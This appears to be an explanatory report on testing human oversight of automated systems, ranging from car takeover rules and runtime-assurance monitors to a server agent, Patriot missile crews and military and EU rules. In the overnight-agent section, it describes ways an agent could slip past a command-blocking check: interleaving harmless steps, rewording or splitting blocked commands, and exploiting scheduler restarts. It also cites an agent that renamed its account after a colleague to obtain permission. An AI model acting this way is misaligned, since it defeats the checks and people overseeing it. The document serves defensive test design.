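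Testers can easily overlook outdated replies. Suppose an engineer approves the deletion of volume 14 at 10:00, but the connection fails and the agent doesn't receive her approval until 10:40. By then, a colleague has started storing data there. Approvals should therefore expire, and testers should delay some replies as well as block others.

Requests that arrive together can overwhelm an engineer who easily handles an average day's load. Suppose one faulty inventory makes five agents ask for help at once, and each request takes ten minutes to handle and must be handled within thirty. She finishes three in time and the other two late, although she could have handled any one of them alone with twenty minutes to spare.

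When it is unclear who is in control, the engineer and the agent may both act, or each may leave the problem to the other. Testers can detect this confusion by freezing the screen just after a handover and asking the engineer, "If you do nothing now, what will happen next?"

### What a car must do when the driver doesn't respond

Vehicle regulators have written detailed rules for some of these failures. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which a car steers and controls its own speed for long periods while the driver stays available to take over. It applies on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic.

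The regulation has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. The original text limited speed to 60 km/h. Since January 2023, an amended version has allowed up to 130 km/h, but a car that goes faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during an automatic stop. Further amendments have followed, and the latest proposal, OICA and CLEPA's *UN R157* (2026), comes from associations of carmakers and parts suppliers. It deals with national traffic rules and consultation between authorities rather than with handovers.

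For an event the car knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must ask the driver to take over early enough that it can still stop before the exit if the driver never responds. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks, it must ask as soon as it detects the problem. It must also ask immediately if a fault prevents it from meeting the regulation, if the driver unbuckles the seat belt, or if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second.

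At 130 km/h, an unanswered request would proceed like this:

| Time since the request | What the car does | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and suspends entertainment on its own screens | 0 m |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Strengthens the warning, which must now include vibration | 144 m |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Switches on its hazard lights and begins to stop | 361 m |
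| About 19 seconds | Comes to a standstill | 524 m |

The distances assume that the car keeps its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, normally the most the regulation allows for this stop. The car would therefore have to request a takeover at least 524 metres before a planned exit, unless it slowed down while waiting.

Ten seconds is longer than the average takeover time in most driving experiments, but the driver won't always have that long. If the car first detects a closed lane 300 metres ahead, it would reach the closure in 8.3 seconds at full speed. The regulation therefore requires the car to be able to stop behind an obstacle by itself, at any speed it is allowed to drive. The driver may get the least time after a severe failure, when the car is also least able to help, because the car may then begin its stop immediately.

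The car takes longer to stop if the driver falls asleep. It must check for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. If it hasn't detected at least two kinds of sign within 30 seconds, it must give a warning, and if the warning has no effect within 15 seconds, it must prompt the driver to take over. The 10-second wait and 9 seconds of braking bring the total to about 64 seconds. At 130 km/h, a sleeping driver could travel a little over two kilometres before the car stopped, although the car would still be steering and monitoring for obstacles.

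The automatic stop must end in the safest place the car can reach. That may be the hard shoulder, or it may be the car's own lane, where other vehicles could hit it. The system then switches off and can't start again until the driver restarts the engine.

Drivers can take back control by holding the wheel while they steer or brake. During a takeover request, they can also do so by holding the wheel alone, if the car confirms they are attentive, for example because they are looking at the road or the mirrors. The car must not then switch to another function that keeps steering for them, which should reduce doubt about who is driving. A driver can still hold the wheel and look ahead without having noticed the lorry in the next lane. These checks can show that drivers are ready to look, but testers would need to ask them questions or watch what they do next to learn whether they understand the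 traffic.

### How inspectors test the handover

The approval authority either runs the tests or watches them, and chooses the exact speeds and other conditions. On a closed track, inspectors may introduce faults or take the car to the edge of its operating conditions. The United Nations checklist includes planned and unplanned requests for the driver to take over, an unbuckled or absent driver, the stronger warning, and the stop the car makes if the driver doesn't respond. Inspectors also confirm that the stop ends only when the driver takes over or the car reaches a standstill, and that the driver can't simply turn the system on again.

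Under the regulation, authorities must simulate a fault in at least one component but must not test several component faults at once. A driver isn't a component, so inspectors could still combine a failed sensor with a driver who doesn't respond. That combination seems well worth testing, since a fault is one of the reasons the car prompts the driver to take over.

Trials on public roads come after the track tests and use a car without faults. Manufacturers may simulate scenarios that are hard to reproduce if they show that the simulation agrees with physical tests, but simulation can't replace the required track and road trials.

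An inspector can test how the car responds to an absent driver by sitting still. The test needs no sample of participants, because the person's behaviour is always the same, so it is one of the cheapest tests of any system that relies on a supervisor. Measuring how often ordinary drivers take over late or steer into another car requires many participants, and nothing on the checklist does this. The pass marks come from the technical requirements for the vehicle. Approval is therefore much better evidence that the car will stop when the driver does nothing than that it will be safe when the driver does the wrong thing.

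### The newer UN rules

In June 2026, the forum that writes the UN's vehicle standards approved rules for automated driving in general, including cars that never need a driver. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that they set common safety requirements and a shared method for checking them. The rules consist of a technical regulation that countries can write into their own laws and a parallel UN Regulation 185, under which countries recognise one another's approvals.

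Regulation 185 isn't in force yet. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives the parties six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and take effect when that period ends in late January 2027.

*The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security company AutoCrypt, explains that the rules separate features that need a person ready to take over from features that don't. A car that needs such a person must check that they are ready before it hands over control. If nobody is available or nobody responds, it must bring itself to a safe state.

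The approach to testing has changed too. UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafting record, reports that the new rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict tests with pass marks. Monitoring can reveal rare handover failures that a few days on a track would miss, but only if manufacturers have to report them. In April 2026, the engineering body SAE proposed new wording for the part of the draft on reporting failed fallbacks. Its rationale, in *ADS* (2026), notes that the draft doesn't require a report when a car reaches its fallback but stops in an unsafe location, a term the draft doesn't define, or when conflicts occur on the way.

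Several governments already want stricter handovers. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists proposals from October 2026 by Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety group. Under these proposals, the car would give up control gradually and take it back if the driver wasn't controlling it safely. Drivers would have to respond appropriately to the handover to count as engaged, and the car would go to its fallback if the driver wasn't engaged when the time ran out. Britain has suggested requirements for cars whose expected remote support doesn't arrive, and the European Commission wants recovery plans for failures that affect a whole fleet. These proposals closely match the rows on misunderstanding, lost connections and simultaneous requests in the server company's table.

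### Runtime assurance

With runtime assurance, a fallback can also begin without a request to anyone. A complex controller normally runs the system while a simple monitor checks its commands. If a command would take the system too close to a limit, the monitor replaces it with one from a backup controller that engineers understand completely. The engineers then have to verify only the monitor and the backup, which is far easier than proving that a neural network will always behave safely. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, call runtime assurance the most likely way to certify advanced aircraft controllers in the near term.

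Testers have to check that the monitor switches early enough. The margin it needs is at least:

fastest approach to the limit × (time between checks + time to switch + time the backup needs)

Suppose a faulty program is filling a disk at 2 gigabytes a minute. The monitor checks the disk every minute and takes up to a minute to switch to the backup, which needs three minutes to stop the program. Stopping the fault can therefore take five minutes, so the monitor must be set to switch when at least 10 gigabytes are free. If another fault could fill the disk at 6 gigabytes a minute, the monitor must be set to at least 30 gigabytes. A monitor set at 10 gigabytes would pass a test that used only the slower fault, but the faster fault would fill the disk before the backup could stop it.

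The backup has to work from any state in which the monitor might switch to it. A script that halts every command may be safe while the agent is idle, but leave a database unusable if the agent was halfway through moving it. Testers should trigger the switch at each step of a long job and check the servers afterwards. They should also look for anything the monitor, the backup and the agent share. If all three use the same outdated inventory, the monitor may fail to switch, and the backup may be no safer than the agent.

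Needless switching can make people turn the protection off. Engineers designed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began using on F-16 fighters in 2014, with this risk in mind. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls the nose up hard. The complex controller in this case is the pilot, and the system uses no machine learning. Its requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. It therefore acts only after the point where a pilot would normally have pulled up. In one study that Hobbs and Li cite, a pilot expected that a single mistake would probably lead pilots to switch such a system off.

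By 2023, the system was credited with saving 13 pilots in 12 aircraft. This is strong evidence that a simple monitor with one fixed manoeuvre can prevent deaths. But a count of saves doesn't include the crashes the system failed to prevent or the times it intervened needlessly, so nobody could use it to calculate a detection rate or a false alarm rate. The server company would need both rates. If its monitor switched needlessly for 1 per cent of harmless actions, it would interrupt about 100 jobs a month. An engineer can dismiss a false alert, but a needless switch may leave a half-finished job for somebody to repair.

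Testers also need to know what happens after the switch. If the agent regains control as soon as the disk has 11 gigabytes free, it may fill the disk again and lose control a minute later. Holding the servers close to the limit for an hour would show whether control keeps passing back and forth.

### An agent with nobody at the keyboard

A similar arrangement can protect an AI agent that works overnight. Suppose an automated check blocks commands that look dangerous. After three blocks in a row, the server agent has to stop and ask the on-call engineer. If she doesn't answer within fifteen minutes, the run ends.

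The limit matters because each new attempt is another chance for a harmful command to get past the check. If the check blocks 90 per cent of harmful commands, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts gets through is 1 − 0.9ᵏ. That is 27 per cent for three attempts and 88 per cent for twenty. An identical command may get the same result every time, so testers should see what happens when the agent rewords it or breaks it into smaller steps.

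An agent can also easily avoid a limit on consecutive blocks, even by accident. If it lists some files after each blocked deletion, it never reaches three blocks in a row and can keep trying all night. A limit on total blocks would stop it, but could also end a long, harmless run in which the check made a few mistakes. Testers should therefore run ordinary jobs for several nights, including jobs with a necessary step that the check wrongly blocks, and count how many end for no good reason.

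When nobody is there to answer, testers should check that:

- the agent treats silence as a refusal, and doesn't answer its own question or look for another account that can give permission
- every process it started also stops, including other agents and commands it scheduled for later
- services still run, and no job is left half done
- temporary passwords and permissions no longer work
- the engineer who arrives in the morning can see what the agent tried, what the check blocked and what remains to be done

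The concern about other accounts is plausible. Wang et al. describe an agent that needed an answer from a colleague and renamed its own account after him.

Some tests should continue long after the run has ended, because the company may have a scheduler that restarts any job that stops unexpectedly and resets the count of blocks to zero. A tester who stopped watching when the first run ended correctly would record a pass. If the scheduler restarts the agent every fifteen minutes from three until eight in the morning, the agent gets twenty runs and sixty attempts. On the same assumptions, the chance that at least one harmful command gets through rises from 27 per cent to 99.8 per cent.

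## Matching the evaluation plan to the level of oversight

Because the server agent can work at a different level for each kind of job, its test plan starts with a list of its functions, and the testers take each function through four steps:

1. Find out what happens if the person does nothing.
2. Check whether the time budget allows a real decision.
3. Name the last barrier between a mistake and its harm.
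4. Choose the tests, participants, environment, sample size and pass mark that suit that barrier.

Suppose the agent makes 500 deletions each month, 4 of them harmful, and 1,500 changes to settings, 3 of them harmful. The other 8,000 actions are restarts and updates, and 3 of those are harmful. The company wants to approve the deletions, supervise the changes to settings, and leave restarts and updates to the agent.

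### Working through the steps

Testers can start by leaving a proposal unanswered to see whether the system acts anyway. Somebody may have added a timeout that approves anything still waiting after an hour, even if the original design documents say that the system acts only after a person approves.

The second step is to compare the time people have with the time they need. An engineer who approves only deletions has about 19 minutes for each, compared with 58 seconds if she approved everything. A supervisor's time is harder to judge because some responses take much longer than the median. If response times are lognormal with a spread of 0.6, the time available must be at least e^(1.645 × 0.6), or about 2.7 times the median response, to keep late responses to 5 per cent, and about 4 times the median to keep them to 1 per cent. Suppose a bad settings change locks customers out after 60 seconds.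 An engineer with a median response of 20 seconds will be late about 3 per cent of the time, but one with a median of 40 seconds will be late a quarter of the time.

If a supervisor has too little time to intervene, the company can change the function. For example, if deletions become irreversible after 30 seconds, the agent could move deleted volumes to a holding area for 24 hours before erasing them. Without such a change, the plan should treat the function as out of the loop, whatever controls the dashboard offers.

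The third step should produce one short statement for each function, such as "the approver rejects the deletion". If the testers can't agree on what to write, the function may have no barrier.

The pass mark in the fourth step depends on how much harm the company will accept:

share of harmful actions that oversight must stop = 1 − harm accepted / harm attempted

If the company accepts one harmful action a month from each of its three groups of functions, approvers must catch at least 75 per cent of harmful deletions, and supervision must stop at least 67 per cent of harmful changes to settings. By the earlier calculation, the monitor and supervisor together stop only 57 per cent of those changes, so they would fail. The company could improve both the monitor and the alerts, or it could require approval for settings too, which would leave approvers about 5 minutes for each request instead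 of 19. Restarts and updates would also fail, because three harmful actions a month is three times the limit, so the agent isn't ready to do this work alone.

To allow for the margin of error, approvers making 60 independent decisions on planted errors would have to catch at least 52, or about 87 per cent, for the lower end of the 95 per cent interval to stay above 75 per cent.

Pass marks can also distort what they measure. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If the server company paid its engineers a bonus for catching planted errors, they might learn to recognise the testers' style instead of reading every proposal. The company can reduce this risk by changing who writes the planted errors and keeping individual results out of pay decisions.

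| | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the person does nothing | The action doesn't happen | The action goes ahead, but somebody could have stopped it | The action goes ahead |
| Last barrier | The approver's judgement | The monitor, the alert and the supervisor's response | The system and its built-in limits |
| Main tests | Interface trials and planted errors | Injected faults and surprise events | Varied runs, searches for failures and tests of the fallback |
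| Participants | People who will approve | People who will supervise, with their usual other work | None, apart from experts who judge the results and somebody who guards the test |
| Environment | The normal queue, with planted proposals that can do no harm | A copy of the system, and drills during normal work | A realistic closed-loop copy, then limited real use |
| Unit of evidence | One person and one planted error | One injected fault for the monitor; one person and one surprise event for the response | One independent run or one operating hour |
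| Pass mark | Catch rate and wrongful rejections | Harm prevented in time, and false alarms | Upper bound on the rate of harm |
| Common mistake | Planting errors that are too frequent or too obvious | Testing people who expect the event | Counting repeats as independent |

Testers can count failures per run for jobs with a beginning and an end, such as clearing a disk, and per operating hour for functions that never stop, such as balancing traffic between servers. If failures come at a constant rate, the rule of three works for hours too, so 1,000 hours without a failure gives an upper bound of about 0.3 per cent an hour. Testers should spread the hours across the operating conditions, because 1,000 quiet hours at night provide little evidence about a busy morning.

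### Nominal and actual control

Patriot, an American air defence system, shows what can happen when a plan skips the second step. It tracks and classifies aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to authorise each launch, while in automatic mode the system launches unless an operator intervenes. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

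John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for decades, analysed these failures in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Crews had little time and had learned to trust the system uncritically. The Army had made them supervisors of a highly automated weapon but still trained them largely through routine drills, which gave them little basis for overruling it. Hawley concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". He also wrote that earlier tests had shown that the software could misclassify targets, but that the Army had neither fully corrected the problem nor prepared crews for it.

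A British military inquiry found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had covered generic threats rather than how to recognise a false alarm. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

Testers could have measured how much control such crews had by planting errors. They could have shown the crews friendly aircraft that the software had labelled as missiles and counted how many they refused to engage. If crews rejected only 5 per cent of these false targets, the software would have to be almost as reliable as if nobody were there. Repeating the test after better training would show whether the crews had gained real control.

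If the person's measured contribution is close to zero, a planner can require the system to meet the pass mark for the level of oversight it actually has. An approver who catches 13.6 per cent of harmful commands, as in Anthropic's experiment, is still in the loop by definition. The server company could keep such an approver, but it should also test the agent almost as strictly as one that works unattended.

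Planners can't rely on official categories to match tests to the level of oversight. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt from this approval if they defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and engage only equipment, such as incoming missiles. Such attacks leave a supervisor the least time to intervene, so the exemption is not evidence that supervisors can intervene effectively. The exemption is still understandable, since a slower defence might get the crew killed, and exempt weapons must pass realistic tests.

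Officials also use the loop terms loosely. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said in June 2026 that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That conflicts with the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, unless the official meant that a person always decides to activate the weapon and remains responsible for it. A tester can't base a test plan on that meaning, because a mistake may happen long after activation.

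Approval can also become nominal when the situation changes after the operator gives it. Just Security describes a hypothetical drone swarm launched against a particular formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The Pentagon's definitions don't make clear whether the drones may then search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. A test could scatter the targets on purpose and record what the drones do. To pass, the drones would at least have to meet the directive's requirement that a weapon break off or ask for further input if it can't complete an engagement within the time and area its operators intended.

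### Are three levels too few?

Engineers have drawn finer distinctions since 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. In its usual form, the person does everything at level 1. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a few at level 3 and one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before acting. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person, at level 8 it informs the person only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it acts by itself and ignores the person.

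Some of these differences change the tests. If the server agent suggests one way to free up a disk, testers can plant an error by making that suggestion a bad one. If it suggests three, they also need cases in which all three are bad, to see whether the approver looks for a fourth. At level 9, they have to test the agent's choice of what to report, because the supervisor may never hear about anything it leaves out.

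*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) added a second dimension by dividing a system's work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each of these to a different degree. The server agent might gather and analyse data with no human check but still need approval to delete anything. The approver would then control the decision but base it on the agent's analysis, including any mistakes, such as wrongly labelling volume 14 "unused".

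The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, wanted to stop using levels of autonomy. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), it objected that the levels direct attention to the computer instead of to how the computer and its operator work together. It also objected that they imply a whole system has one level, although it may be doing many things at once under different degrees of control. The board recommended that designers instead specify which decisions people should make and which the machine should make, and recognise that this division may change between mission phases and ranks of command.

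These are good reasons not to assign one level to a whole system. They are weaker objections to a plan that classifies each function separately, which already comes close to the board's list of who decides what. Within such a plan, the three levels still help testers identify the last barrier, which determines which people, if any, they need to recruit. Where a finer scale suggests an extra test case, such as three bad options, testers can add it without creating a fourth level.

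Classifying by function has its own weakness because several functions may depend on the same person. An alert about a settings change may arrive while the engineer is checking a deletion, so she could pass a separate test of each job but fail when she has to do both at once. The plan should therefore include at least one trial that runs all the functions for a normal shift, with planted errors and injected faults in several of them.

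### What carries over when the system gets more freedom

A company that has approved its agent's actions for months will have a large log, and may want to use it as evidence for letting the agent act by itself. The log is good evidence of what the agent proposed, but the approvers' decisions may be a poor guide to whether those proposals were right.

Suppose approvers caught 13.6 per cent of harmful proposals and wrongly rejected 3 per cent of harmless ones. A month's log would show about 301 rejections, only one or two of them of harmful proposals, and would list eight or nine other harmful proposals as approved. An analyst who treated the approvers' decisions as correct would overestimate the agent's error rate thirtyfold. If the company then scored a new version against those decisions, it would reward the version for repeating the harmful actions and penalise it for correct actions that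 an approver had once rejected.

The company needs experts to judge the proposals without seeing what the approver decided. A random sample won't find many errors, since 1,000 approved proposals would contain about one harmful action. It would be better to review every deletion, since harmful actions are more common among deletions, and a sample of everything else.

Experts miss errors too, but comparing the findings of two experts who work separately gives an estimate of how many they missed. If the first finds 6 harmful proposals, the second finds 5, and 3 of these are the same, the estimated total is 6 × 5 / 3, or 10. Between them they have found 8, so about 2 remain. This estimate is probably too low, because both experts are likely to notice the same obvious errors and overlook the same subtle ones.

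Even a perfect answer key reflects only how engineers used the agent when they had to approve every step. Once the agent can work alone, they may give it longer and vaguer jobs. The company can limit this difference by releasing one function at a time and keeping the jobs the same for the first few months.

When a company moves from supervised to unattended work, it can no longer use its evidence about the supervisor, but its evidence about the monitor may become more useful. A monitor that detects 90 per cent of harmful actions before they take effect could block them itself instead of raising an alert. It would then stop 9 of the 10 harmful actions a month, compared with fewer than 6 when the engineer has to notice each alert and respond. However, false alarms would now stop harmless jobs, and the company would have to test the blocking like any other runtime assurance.

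Logs also stop being useful for testing if developers train the agent on them. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), known as Manual 5000.101, requires an independent test set that has no items in common with the development data and that testers keep from the developers. The set should include situations like those in the training data as well as new ones. The server company could do this by locking away one month of its log and the experts' judgements before anybody uses the rest to improve the agent.

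### When to test again

Under Manual 5000.101, a military programme has to decide before fielding what will trigger further tests afterwards. For the server agent, the list might be:

- **A new level of oversight**, or a new way of moving between levels.
- **A new model**, or a change to the agent's instructions, tools, monitor or approval screen.
- **More work per person**, such as five agents to supervise instead of one.
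- **Different staff, shifts or training.** Uber's reduction of its test crews from two people to one would have qualified.
- **New operating conditions**, such as a migration to another data centre.
- **An unexpected change in routine figures.** If the monitor normally raises 109 alerts a month and the alerts are independent, chance alone will rarely produce more than 140.

The Department of Defense uses similar triggers for weapons. A modified autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures differ substantially from what officials approved. Testers must also examine each new operating state, and they may have to retest the whole system if the way the weapon moves between states changes. These triggers mostly concern the weapon and its surroundings. Changes in workload and staffing should count equally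 wherever a person is the last safeguard, because they can lower the share of errors that person catches even when the software stays the same.

The company can rerun automated tests of the agent overnight after each update, but it can't gather 60 fresh decisions from its engineers every week. It could repeat the human tests only when a change affects what people see, how much they have to do or how often the agent is wrong. A new model could affect all three. If it halves the number of harmful proposals, approvers will see errors even less often and may miss a larger share of them, so the harm could fall by less than half.

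In its guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends testing throughout a system's life and warns that traditional purchasing assumes a system stays the same once it is in use. It also acknowledges a conflict between testing fast enough to be useful and testing well enough to be credible. Deciding in advance which changes trigger retesting helps keep testing credible, because a manager in a hurry can't redefine a major change as a minor one.

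### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those employers use to choose between job applicants, to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies, remain aware of the temptation to rely on it too much, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The measurements described earlier cover most of these requirements. Comprehension questions test whether people interpret output correctly, planted errors test whether they disregard bad output, and surprise events test whether they stop the system in time. However, the article does not set a minimum catch rate or a maximum response time.

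For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anybody acts on it. Testers should plant false matches and count how many both people confirm.

Article 14 was due to apply to most listed uses, including recruitment, from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. The server agent would probably fall outside the high-risk category unless it was a safety component of critical digital infrastructure.

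In *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) describe a choice between checklists and experiments for inspectors checking that oversight is effective. Checklists are simple but may fail to show whether oversight works. Experiments measure that directly, but they require more resources and depend on the setting. Langer et al. also point out that somebody has to decide when a compliance test is out of date, and that standards such as "effective" are hard to turn into measurements.

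A checklist for the server agent might ask whether the dashboard has a stop button, whether the engineer has had training, and whether the manual mentions over-reliance. The company could answer yes to all three even if the engineer never presses the button in time. Patriot's crews had controls and training, so they might also have passed. A checklist is still an easy way to find a missing button, which should be installed before anyone runs an experiment.

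The cost of experiments also depends on who has to run them. A supplier can test its interface on representative users but can't test the staff of every customer. The AI Act already divides the duties in roughly this way. Suppliers must design for oversight, and organisations that use high-risk systems must assign it to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It would make sense for the supplier to publish a set of planted errors and a test procedure, and for each customer to run a small trial with its own staff and workload. Customers would have to keep the staff being tested from seeing the planted errors before the trial.

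The American defence rules put more emphasis on tests. A Department of Defense directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not necessarily mean that a person approves each engagement. According to Just Security, the term has no agreed definition, and in 2016 American diplomats described the vagueness as deliberate because the right level depends on the circumstances. The directive is more specific about interfaces, which must show trained operators what they have to do and what the system will do, give clear feedback on its status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Before a weapon is fielded, senior officials must verify that its interface, training and capabilities have together been shown to allow appropriate judgement. They can ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive this review for urgent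 military need.

Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 comes closest to requiring the tests that human oversight needs. Testers have to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it leaves its expected range, and whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. Testers must also measure response times and how often the system performs unintended tasks. Each programme has to define what counts as adequate testing. The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature, so it wouldn't cover an agent built on a language model even if the armed forces used one. The directive excludes cyberspace capabilities and systems that aren't weapons. A company with a server agent can borrow from both documents but can't claim to comply with either.

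The directive may soon change, because the White House memorandum of June 2026 set a deadline of 3 September for updating it. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the department has issued an update, so the January 2023 text is still the one to plan by. A defence team should check for a new version before it settles its pass marks.

The memorandum calls for rigorous testing and for AI that people can control, but also tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which a person on the loop could do without approving anything. In a letter to the defence secretary a week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty revision could compress testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgement, and asked how the department would prevent attacks on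 friendly forces. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version, told NOTUS that he was less concerned because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons.

Congress may settle part of the question by law. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would make the department report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety tests with Congress. It would also forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but NOTUS reported in June that the draft didn't specify what that meant.
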